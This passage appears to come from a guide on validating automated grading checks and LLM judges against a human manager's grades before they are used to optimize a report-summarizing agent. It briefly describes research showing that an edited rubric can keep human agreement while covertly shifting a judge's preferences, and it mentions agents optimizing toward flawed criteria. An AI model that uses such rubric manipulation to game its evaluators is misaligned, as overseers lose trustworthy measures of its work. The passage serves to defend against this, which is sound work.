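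Twenty grades give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the checks agree with the manager on 18 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) also showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an edited rubric can keep its agreement with people on a benchmark while shifting a judge's preferences on other material, so agreement figures alone aren't enough for an audit. The locked grades should therefore include grades of summaries written after optimization, on the subjects the agent actually writes about.

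The manager should grade these summaries before seeing the checks' verdicts. A judge model gave far fewer false approvals when it had to commit to its own answer first, and the same order may keep people from being swayed by the verdicts. This order also has a drawback, since TiCoder participants who had to supply a result made more mistakes than those who only had to confirm one.

**The audit needs repeating when the criteria change.** After reading twenty short summaries, the manager may decide that they say too little about how the figures were collected. The developer then has to revise the checks and ask the manager to regrade the affected summaries, because the old grades would pull the checks back towards the old criteria. A new model or a new kind of report also calls for another audit, because either can produce summaries unlike those the manager has judged. Automatic signals such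 as the self-internalization gap won't show that the manager no longer agrees with the rubric.

### Fatigue, approval by default and disagreement

Reading 59 summaries at three minutes each takes about three hours. That is reasonable for checks that will train a model used by thousands of people, but not for one quarterly report, where the manager could edit the draft instead. EvalGen's grading screen has an "I'm Tired" button, and some participants stopped after ten grades. A developer with ten minutes of a manager's time should probably spend them on the table and a few pairs, since those can expose a wrong criterion before the agent starts working towards it.

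A tired manager is also more likely to approve checks by default. A developer can test for this by including a check that is plainly wrong, such as one that rewards summaries for mentioning the weather. If the manager approves it, their approval of the other checks means little. This test catches only inattention. A manager who reads carefully may still accept a plausible check such as the ban on "may", which is why the audit also includes questions about outputs.

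The hardest limit is that one check may have to represent several people's judgments. When three of the engineers at Google first judged 52 bug fixes using their own rubrics, their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). When two of them used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. But each engineer's verdicts also changed considerably with the rubric, so the agreement that a shared rubric can produce doesn't show that its criteria are right.

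Even with the edited rubrics, three raters disagreed on 34 of 115 fixes. Shi and colleagues traced 15 of these disagreements to requirements that someone had overlooked, which a second look can correct. Another nine were about whether a fix may contain unnecessary changes, and rechecking doesn't resolve those because the raters want different things.

The same could happen with the summaries if a finance director wants every caveat and a sales director wants a single page. Averaging their grades might produce a check that rewards two-page summaries with half the caveats, which neither asked for. Having both grade the same pairs separately would at least show where they disagree. They could then agree on one standard, or the developer could write a separate check for each reader.
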